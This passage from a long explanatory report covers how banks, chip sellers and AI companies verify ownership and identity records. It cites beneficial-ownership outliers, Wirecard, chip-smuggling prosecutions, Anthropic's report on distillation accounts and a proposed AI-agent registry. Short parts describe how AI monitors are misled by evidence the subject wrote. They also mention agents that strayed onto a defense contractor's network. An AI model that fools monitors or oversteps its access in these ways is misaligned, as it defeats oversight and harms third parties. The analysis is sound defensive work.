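They first established what an ordinary entry looks like so they could find entries very different from it. Their data was from June 7, 2024, before identity checks were mandatory. After merging duplicates and removing dissolved companies and ended relationships, they had about 5.2 million individual owners, 6.1 million companies and other entities, and 6.5 million links between them.

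| What they counted | Commonest case | Most extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Companies per individual owner | One, for 88% of owners | 1,296 |
| Corporate owners, where a company lists no individual | One, for 64% of such companies | 18 |
| Individual owners, where at least one holds several kinds of rights | One, for 80% of such companies | 41 |

The 41 owners had each declared between 25 and 50 percent of the votes, which adds up to at least 1,025 percent. But the company's name shows that it is the kind flat owners form to manage their own building, so they may have misunderstood the form. The person with 1,296 companies had links to a formation agent that sells shelf companies, which are ready-made for buyers who don't want to set up a new one. Jofre and Knobel stress that such numbers don't prove wrongdoing. They recommend a closer look at people linked to more than 20 companies, who are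 probably senior managers or nominees.

The researchers couldn't calculate a detection rate or false-alarm rate because nobody knows which entries are false. More than 1.1 million entities had no ownership record, and the data don't show which were exempt, which had made a mistake and which had broken the law. Britain also keeps shareholder lists separately in a form that software can't easily analyze, so the researchers couldn't reconstruct chains of ownership.

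Hale's entry exactly fits the most common pattern on the register, in which one person holds shares, votes and the right to appoint the board, usually with more than 75 percent of the shares and votes. Outlier analysis does make falsification harder for people who use companies in bulk. Someone who wanted 1,296 companies with a different owner for each would need 1,296 front directors, and any of them might talk to the police.

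The whole register can also show how people respond to a new rule. *Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026) studies the start of mandatory identity checks in November 2025. Verification rose by 46.2 percentage points among owners who were also directors, but companies were 5.4 to 12.6 points more likely to use a loophole that let them delay verification for up to a year by filing early. The paper recommends treating strategic early filing as a warning sign. Some honest companies presumably filed early too, to postpone the check, so early filing is a weak sign by itself.

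The researchers also examined the agents who verify people on behalf of Companies House. The tenth of agents they scored as riskiest carried out 40.7 percent of agents' verifications of owners based abroad. Inspecting those agents would place no burden on honest company owners, and it might invalidate more false entries than rechecking owners one by one.

### Asking the issuer

If a bank doubts a letter, it can ask the office that supposedly issued it. The bank must find the contact details itself, such as in a regulator's list of licensed banks, because a forger could have supplied the phone number on the letter. This check catches most fabricated records if the issuer answers. For example, PwC's denial exposed the company that had falsely named it as auditor. The check doesn't catch a false statement that the issuer itself believes.

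Wirecard is a difficult case because its auditor, EY, had confirmations that appeared to come from outside the company. Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It reported that trustees held large sums for it in bank accounts in Asia. On June 18, 2020, it announced that EY couldn't find enough evidence that €1.9 billion in such accounts existed, about a quarter of its balance sheet. The announcement mentioned signs that EY had received spurious confirmations from the trustee or the trustee's banks.

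The two Philippine banks named in the documents replied that Wirecard wasn't their client. The governor of the Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system, and that one of the banks suspected an employee of fabricating a certificate. On June 22, Wirecard conceded that the €1.9 billion probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. Prosecutors in Singapore charged a director of an earlier trustee based there with falsifying letters about money the firm did not hold.

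The supposed confirmations involved people outside Wirecard, perhaps including a real bank employee. An AI monitor that counted sources would have found a trustee and two banks in agreement with the company. But a trustee works for the company that appoints it, and an employee's signature isn't an answer from the bank. The banks' formal replies settled the question in days. A request to pay out part of the balance would also have been harder to defeat than any letter, though a fraudster with wealthy friends could borrow the money for a day.

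In Merrowby's case, a call to the other bank would expose an imitation letter. If the account is real, the other bank will confirm it, but the call won't show who owns the company.

When a bank checks directly with a foreign bank, the main burden on honest customers is delay. The foreign bank may not answer a stranger, or may need the customer's consent first. An AI agent could cheaply send and follow up on thousands of such requests, which might let banks run this check routinely instead of only in doubtful cases. The agent would have to get the contact details from somewhere other than the customer's file or an ordinary web search, since the customer could have influenced both.

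### Signed documents and passport chips

A digital signature lets software check a document without contacting anyone. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the document's contents, and anyone can test that code with the matching public key. If someone changes a single character, the test fails.

The chip in a modern passport holds the name, date of birth and portrait, along with a signature from the issuing state. A phone can read the chip and check the signature against the state's published certificate. An exact copy of the data would pass this test too, so many chips also answer a challenge that requires a secret key stored in the chip, which a copy wouldn't have. The bank then compares the signed portrait with the applicant's face.

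Unlike image forensics, digital signature checks don't get weaker as image generators improve, because an altered or AI-made passport has no valid signature, however good the picture. Issuers could also sign bank letters, audit reports and register extracts. To forge such a document, an adversary would then have to steal a signing key or persuade a keyholder to sign. At Wirecard, signatures would have ruled out a document from an employee with no authority to sign, but not one from an official who had that authority.

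A signature proves who issued a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The chip in Hale's passport would pass every test because the passport is his. A signed register extract naming him as owner would prove only that Companies House published the entry. A monitor that treated the valid signature as proof that the entry was true would repeat the mistake of reading "verified" as "verified owner". Honest people can also fail the chip check because they have no passport, their passport has no chip, or their phone can't read it.

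### Following the money

A payment history is harder to fake than a bank letter, which describes only one moment, because the history takes months to build and every payment involves other parties. A supplier has to receive the money, and the supplier's bank keeps its own record of the payment. If Merrowby claims five years of trade, the bank can request five years of statements directly from Merrowby's previous bank. Buying a shelf company would give Lorne an old registration date but no customers or suppliers.

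A history is also one of the few records that could reveal Lorne. He controls Merrowby for its money, so some of it has to reach him eventually. Payments for his rent or car would contradict the claim that Hale is the owner, and Hale's account might show only a small monthly fee. Lorne can delay this by taking cash or spending through other companies, which takes time and adds fees. Shell companies can also trade with one another to produce a long, consistent history in which every counterparty is false.

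New firms and people who have always lived on cash have no banking history, so a bank that required years of statements from everyone would turn them away when they tried to open their first account.

The payment history on a public blockchain is much harder to falsify than a bank statement. Many computers keep copies of the same ledger, which anyone can read, and one participant can't rewrite an old payment without overpowering the rest of the network. But the ledger lists addresses, which are strings of characters, and does not record who controls them.

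Fu and colleagues measured how well an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra can follow stolen money through such a ledger. In each of 24 cases, the agent started with a few transfers known to belong to the case. It could then look up accounts and transactions for up to 50 rounds before submitting the transfers it considered part of the case. The researchers compared its answers with labels from earlier studies, which had relied on public reports and known addresses.

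| Case | Transfers that belong to the case | Share the agent came across | Share it submitted | Share of its submission that was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 cases | 28,800 | 84.7% | 59.7% | 80.8% |
| Bybit, 2025 | 199,518 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 94.2% |
| Upbit, 2019 | 431,719 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Bitpoint, 2019 | 52 | 100% | 94.2% | 7.6% |

The agent did well in most cases but explored only a tiny part of the largest ones. In the Bitpoint case, it submitted 648 transfers, and only 49 of them carried the label. The earlier studies may have wrongly left the label off some of the other 599, but an exchange that froze every account on the agent's list would probably have frozen the accounts of many people who had no part in the theft.

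None of the false trails came from an altered ledger. Launderers instead use mixers, which pool many people's funds before paying them out, or move value to another blockchain. In one case the agent left out some payments because it couldn't tell, after the funds had mixed, whether they came from the stolen money. Even a complete trace would still end at an address. Researchers can group addresses that seem to have one owner, but naming that owner requires a record from outside the blockchain, such as an exchange's customer file, which depends on the same identity checks as a bank's. According to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), no institution is responsible for identifying who controls a crypto wallet.

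### Random audits and site visits

An investigator who visits Merrowby can see whether it has any garden tools, ask Hale how he chooses suppliers, and call one of them. A company with no business will usually fail such a visit, and so will a front director who knows nothing about the trade. Anyone who went to the South Croydon address shared by thousands of companies could see the uncollected mail. But Hale might pass if he were well briefed and had a few boxes of tools.

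Lorne can lower his risk score by editing his file, but this doesn't change his chance of a visit if the bank chooses companies at random. Random visits may be too rare to deter him, though. Suppose the bank visits 2 percent of its business customers each year and a visit exposes a front company half the time. Merrowby then has a 1 percent risk of exposure each year and a 97 percent chance of avoiding it for three years. If the account is worth £50,000 a year to Lorne, the threat of a visit alone would deter him only if exposure cost him about £5 million.

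Random checks are more useful for measuring which types of record are reliable. If a bank picks 500 letters at random, asks the issuers about each one and finds 10 false, then probably 1 to 4 percent of all its letters are false. An AI monitor can't estimate this rate from the letters alone. Asking the issuers takes less work than making 500 visits, and the bank can repeat the check every year to notice when a type of record becomes less reliable.

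Nearly all customers are honest, so nearly all the people random audits inconvenience are too. A visitor may also wrongly conclude that a business run from a kitchen table doesn't exist.

### Recording who wrote each fact

A monitor could record who wrote each fact instead of treating tool results as the only source of truth. It could then decline to draw any conclusion supported only by facts from the person under review. For Merrowby's file, that might look like this:

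| Claim | Support in the file | Who wrote or chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Hale is a real person | Passport | Passport office | Supported, if the chip passes |
| Merrowby has existed for two years | Registration date | Registrar | Supported |
| Merrowby banks elsewhere | Letter attached by Hale | Unknown until the other bank confirms it | Open |
| Merrowby imports garden tools | Accounts and a trade article | Hale, and perhaps a publicist | No independent support |
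| Hale owns Merrowby | Register entry and ownership chart | Hale or Lorne | No independent support |
| The owner has no criminal past | News search for "Daniel Hale" | Journalists, but Hale supplied the name | No independent support |

The last row is the most valuable. The search was genuine and found nothing on Hale, but the file contains no independent evidence that Hale is the owner. An ordinary monitor would count the clean search in Merrowby's favor.

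Nobody appears to have tested this design on customer files. Since search agents seemed to treat three invented pages as independent sources, the labels shouldn't depend on the model's impression of a document. Ordinary software can record whether a file came from the customer's upload or straight from the issuer, and the customer can't change that record by writing a more convincing document. The software can't detect indirect influence, though, and at Wirecard it would have labeled the trustee as a third party. Labels therefore need to include who chose the source as well as who wrote the document.

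A monitor that refused every company whose only evidence of ownership was its own statements would refuse most small companies in Britain. When the monitor can't reach a conclusion, it has to ask for one more piece of evidence, ideally something the bank can observe for itself, such as whose account paid for the shares or who gives the payment instructions. Honest owners could usually provide this quickly. Lorne would have to fabricate it or run everything through Hale, which would mean trusting Hale with the money.

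### People without papers

Each of these checks requires something that some honest people don't have. Refugees, for example, may hold documents from an office that no longer exists or that would be dangerous to contact. In February 2025, FATF amended its standards to encourage simplified checks where risks are lower. FATF (2025) noted that about 1.4 billion people still had no bank account. It later updated its guidance on financial inclusion, according to FinDev Gateway's *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures* (2025).

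Adding checks can quickly increase the share of honest customers who fail at least one. If 95 percent of honest customers can pass each of five checks and their failures are unrelated, only 77 percent can pass all five. The failures probably overlap, because someone with no passport is also likely to have no bank history and no press coverage. Fewer people then fail, perhaps 5 or 10 percent, but they fail nearly every check at every bank. Banks exclude more honest customers when they avoid whole groups to be safe. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime attributes this practice, known as de-risking, partly to legal uncertainty.

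A bank could accept any sufficient combination of records instead of requiring the full set. A refugee, for example, might have an employer who can confirm a job and a landlord who can confirm an address. But Lorne would choose whichever combination he found easiest to falsify, so the bank would need to know roughly how hard each one is to fake.

The conflict is sharpest for the simplest companies. FATF suggests that countries may check only identity when the legal owner, director and beneficial owner of a very small company are the same person. This spares millions of honest sole owners further checks that would rarely reveal anything. On paper, Merrowby also qualifies. A bank could accept such companies after an identity check and keep their payment limits low until they build up a history. Lorne would then have little to gain at first, but the limits would also hold back an honest importer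 who has to pay a supplier £40,000 in the first month.

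## Where does the oversight of AI depend on records like these?

Governments and AI companies use records like these to decide who may buy advanced chips and who may use certain models, and some legal scholars want a similar system for AI agents. If Lorne wanted restricted AI chips instead of a bank account, he could order them through Merrowby, and the seller would read much the same file as the bank: a register entry, an ownership chart, a website and a few signed statements.

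### What a chip buyer signs

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security fears that the chips could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Diversion means that a buyer in a permitted country sends the chips on to a forbidden one. A seller can't see where a server will be in six months, so it asks for an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods. If the buyer lies, the statement contains a false entry that close study of the document won't expose.

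The guidance therefore says sellers should verify a buyer's incorporation date, ownership structure and data-center capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. Mondaq's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists warning signs, such as a buyer that never bought advanced chips before October 2022, is vague about its parent company, or has an address similar to one on a restricted list.

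A careful adversary can avoid most of these warning signs with better paperwork, for example by buying an older company and naming a plausible parent company. A purchase history is harder to invent, but an honest new data-center business would also lack one.

### Allegations and admissions

The checks seem to have worked in a case involving a Thai company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* sets out the charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, which no court had tested when prosecutors announced them in March 2026. Prosecutors say that in October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for the company for about $170 million, and that 600 of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. They say he certified that the servers weren't going to China and later paid more than $20 million in advance.

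When English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip maker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with a second Thai company and another signed certificate, but that order also failed. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro alerted law enforcement. The certificates did not stop either order, and suspicion arose instead from the email thread and the chip maker's own attempt to confirm the end user.

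The checks did much worse in the largest case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and the company's executives falsified the records behind this claim, and that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

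In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in person, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already left. They allege that Sun later helped stage some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

If the allegations are true, a site visit failed because the inspectors counted objects without testing them. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed the replicas. The alleged conspirators also included a board member and a manager of the manufacturer. A bank in Merrowby's position assumes that Lorne has nobody working inside it, but a seller can't always assume the same.

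Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

| Case | Record that prosecutors call false | Latest stage reported |
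|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan, New York and Virginia | Claims that the goods were for permitted customers, and labels with an invented brand | Charges, December 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Orders in the name of a real-estate company | Indictment, November 2025 |
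| Thai companies | Two signed end-user certificates | Charges, March 2026 |
| Super Micro servers | End-user records, with replicas to support them | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |

The Hao Global row is based on admissions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The shipping papers hid the destination, but the payments pointed to it, and Hsu couldn't alter the banks' records of them.

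Janford Realtor looks easier to catch. Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that two of the defendants owned the firm and used it as a front to order chips for Chinese customers. According to prosecutors, it had never completed a property deal (EconoTimes). An AI monitor that compared a buyer's line of business with its order should flag an estate agent ordering data-center chips, but it would miss a front company that called itself a cloud provider.

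These cases show which methods investigators have uncovered, but not how much diversion succeeds.

### The buyer's parent company

Software that screens only a customer's current name would miss a renamed subsidiary of a blacklisted company, even if no record is false. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two California customers of Nvidia with Chinese owners. ChinaTechNews' *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that one of them changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent, and that some of these companies leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The findings don't establish that either company broke the law, since a sale within the United States is not an export.

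The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made ownership more important when it took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule restricts chip exports to data centers abroad that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Exporters and data centers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter reports the sale.

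The license requirement addresses a weakness shown by a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes. Shipping papers in that case named Malaysia or Singapore and seemed valid because neither destination needed a license at the time. But the exemption gives buyers a reason to claim a US headquarters, and sellers have no federal ownership record they can use to confirm who is behind a California company.

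Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control on data centers applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The control also covers a data center that takes on such customers after the original sale. The exporter's knowledge depends largely on what customers disclose. The record of a customer's ultimate parent is therefore the weakest in the chip trade, and a customer with a willing front owner can misstate it as easily as Merrowby did.

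### Locating the chip

Chips are physical, so a seller can test some claims about them without trusting any document. One proposed check would have each chip use a secret key inside it to sign a reply to a message from a trusted server, while the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which moves 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and can't be in mainland China.

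When a test estimates a chip's distance from how quickly it replies, an adversary can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't remove the delay that distance causes. A replica with no working chip couldn't reply at all. However, an honest data center with a poor connection might fail the test, and someone who extracted a chip's key could answer from elsewhere.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. A server can stay in Malaysia while a customer in China uses it over the internet. To identify the user, the seller again has to rely on ownership records and evidence of use, such as payments and network connections.

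### Customers of AI companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says the developers were practicing distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic says these accounts broke its terms of service and regional access limits.

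The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't be unusual for a busy programmer. A monitor that judged one account at a time could miss a campaign like this, just as a bank that reads one file at a time can't see that thousands of companies are using the same stranger's address. The AI company has an advantage because it holds all the accounts and wrote the usage logs itself.

The attribution is Anthropic's own, and it competes with the three developers. The count covers only the accounts that Anthropic found.

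AI companies can also give selected customers more freedom in cyber and biology work, where an attacker and a defender may ask the same question. These trusted-access programs must decide whether an applicant really is, for example, a security tester or a vaccine researcher. Anthropic's figure of 24,000 accounts doesn't measure how often applicants lie about their purpose.

The stated purpose is the weakest record in such an application because nobody else can confirm what the applicant plans to do. The applicant's job is easier to check, since the AI company can ask the employer through contact details it found independently. A tester who claims to work on a company's website could prove it by placing a code there that the AI company chose. But an independent researcher may have no employer to ask, and a genuine employee can lend an account to someone else, much as Hale lends his name.

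Usage logs are stronger evidence than an application. If a tester writes in his application that he examines his employer's systems and then spends a week probing a hospital's, the logs won't match his application. But the mismatch appears only after he has had access, and an adversary could spread the work over several accounts so that none looks suspicious. More generally, a monitor that judges an AI system by reading the system's own reports has the same problem as the bank, because the party under review wrote the evidence.

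### A register of AI agents

An AI agent that buys goods or signs contracts raises the question of who is responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $10,000 in one market until a set date.

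A national registry would list every A-corp with its owners and public keys. When an agent offered to buy something, the seller's software would check the agent's signature against the registry within milliseconds and refuse any purchase beyond the agent's permissions. Arbel and colleagues call the registry the "trusted root" of this system. They doubt that voluntary use would be enough, partly because some sellers would rather not know whom they deal with. They would eventually require agents that act in public to register and businesses to check the credentials, as KYC law requires banks to check their customers' identities.

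The registry's signature check would be strong, but its weakest record would be the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare the registry to the certificates that secure websites, but these show only that a browser has reached the right site, not that the person behind it is honest. They also suggest state company registries could take on the work, although states generally don't record who owns a company.

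Britain's experience suggests that people would file false declarations if the registry accepted them unchecked. If it checked identities, Hale could pass, and every signature would then be traced to him, the wrong man. He could also own many A-corps. One person on the British register was linked to 1,296 companies, and software could run Hale's A-corps without his involvement. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the other party in a deal would not ordinarily see the owner's identity, and investigators would obtain it when necessary. This protects honest owners' privacy, but outsiders found the cluster of companies in Leeds only because they could download the whole register.

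Naming a false owner would undermine only part of the scheme. Arbel and colleagues want to connect each action to a human, which they call "thin" identity. They also want the law to treat each A-corp as a lasting actor with its own goals and assets, which they call "thick" identity. A court could take an A-corp's money without knowing who was behind it, which would give the AIs running it a reason to avoid harm. A required deposit would be better evidence than an owner's name, because the registry could confirm the balance with the bank. But the owner might withdraw anything beyond the deposit and start again with a new A-corp. Arbel and colleagues say one objection they have to answer is that criminals could switch identities.

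Many owners would have no reason to lie. In the example that opens the paper, AI agents sent to improve a home internet connection end up using a defense contractor's network, though the homeowner never intended it. For accidents like this, a register of honest declarations would help a victim find the person responsible.

Some engineers are trying to establish trust between agents without naming an owner. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004 covers agents' identity and reputation, and ERC-8183 would hold a buyer's payment until an evaluator confirmed that the seller had delivered. Both had seen little use by early 2026.

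Reputations can be faked like trading histories between shell companies, because one person could run a hundred agents that praise one another. Money held until delivery is harder to falsify, but Mao and colleagues warn that a compromised evaluator would open a new route for attack.

### Where the comparison with money laundering fails

A seller of large AI servers could reasonably tolerate a false-alarm rate that would overwhelm a bank, because it might have only a few hundred major buyers. A bank with a million customers would get thousands of false alerts even at a low rate. If the seller had 200 major buyers and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the honest ones, it would have about 40 companies to visit, which is affordable when a single order can be worth $170 million.

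Large orders also help the adversary. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that prosecutors accuse one company owner of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of equipment. With that much money at stake, an adversary can afford a warehouse and thousands of replicas, whereas the £10,000 bank letter in the earlier example was enough to stop most launderers.

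Servers leave physical traces that money doesn't. Each one has a serial number and a location, and a working data center uses electricity that a power company measures. Servers with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can each draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need roughly 21 megawatts. The servers in the Super Micro case were supposedly in storage, so there would have been no electricity bill to check, but a buyer that leaves expensive machines in a warehouse should have to explain why.

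A bank sees only a customer's payments, while an AI company can read every request its customers make, within the limits of its privacy commitments. The AI company therefore has much better evidence. But it can't take back what a customer has already learned, whereas a bank that catches Lorne late can still freeze whatever is left in Merrowby's account.
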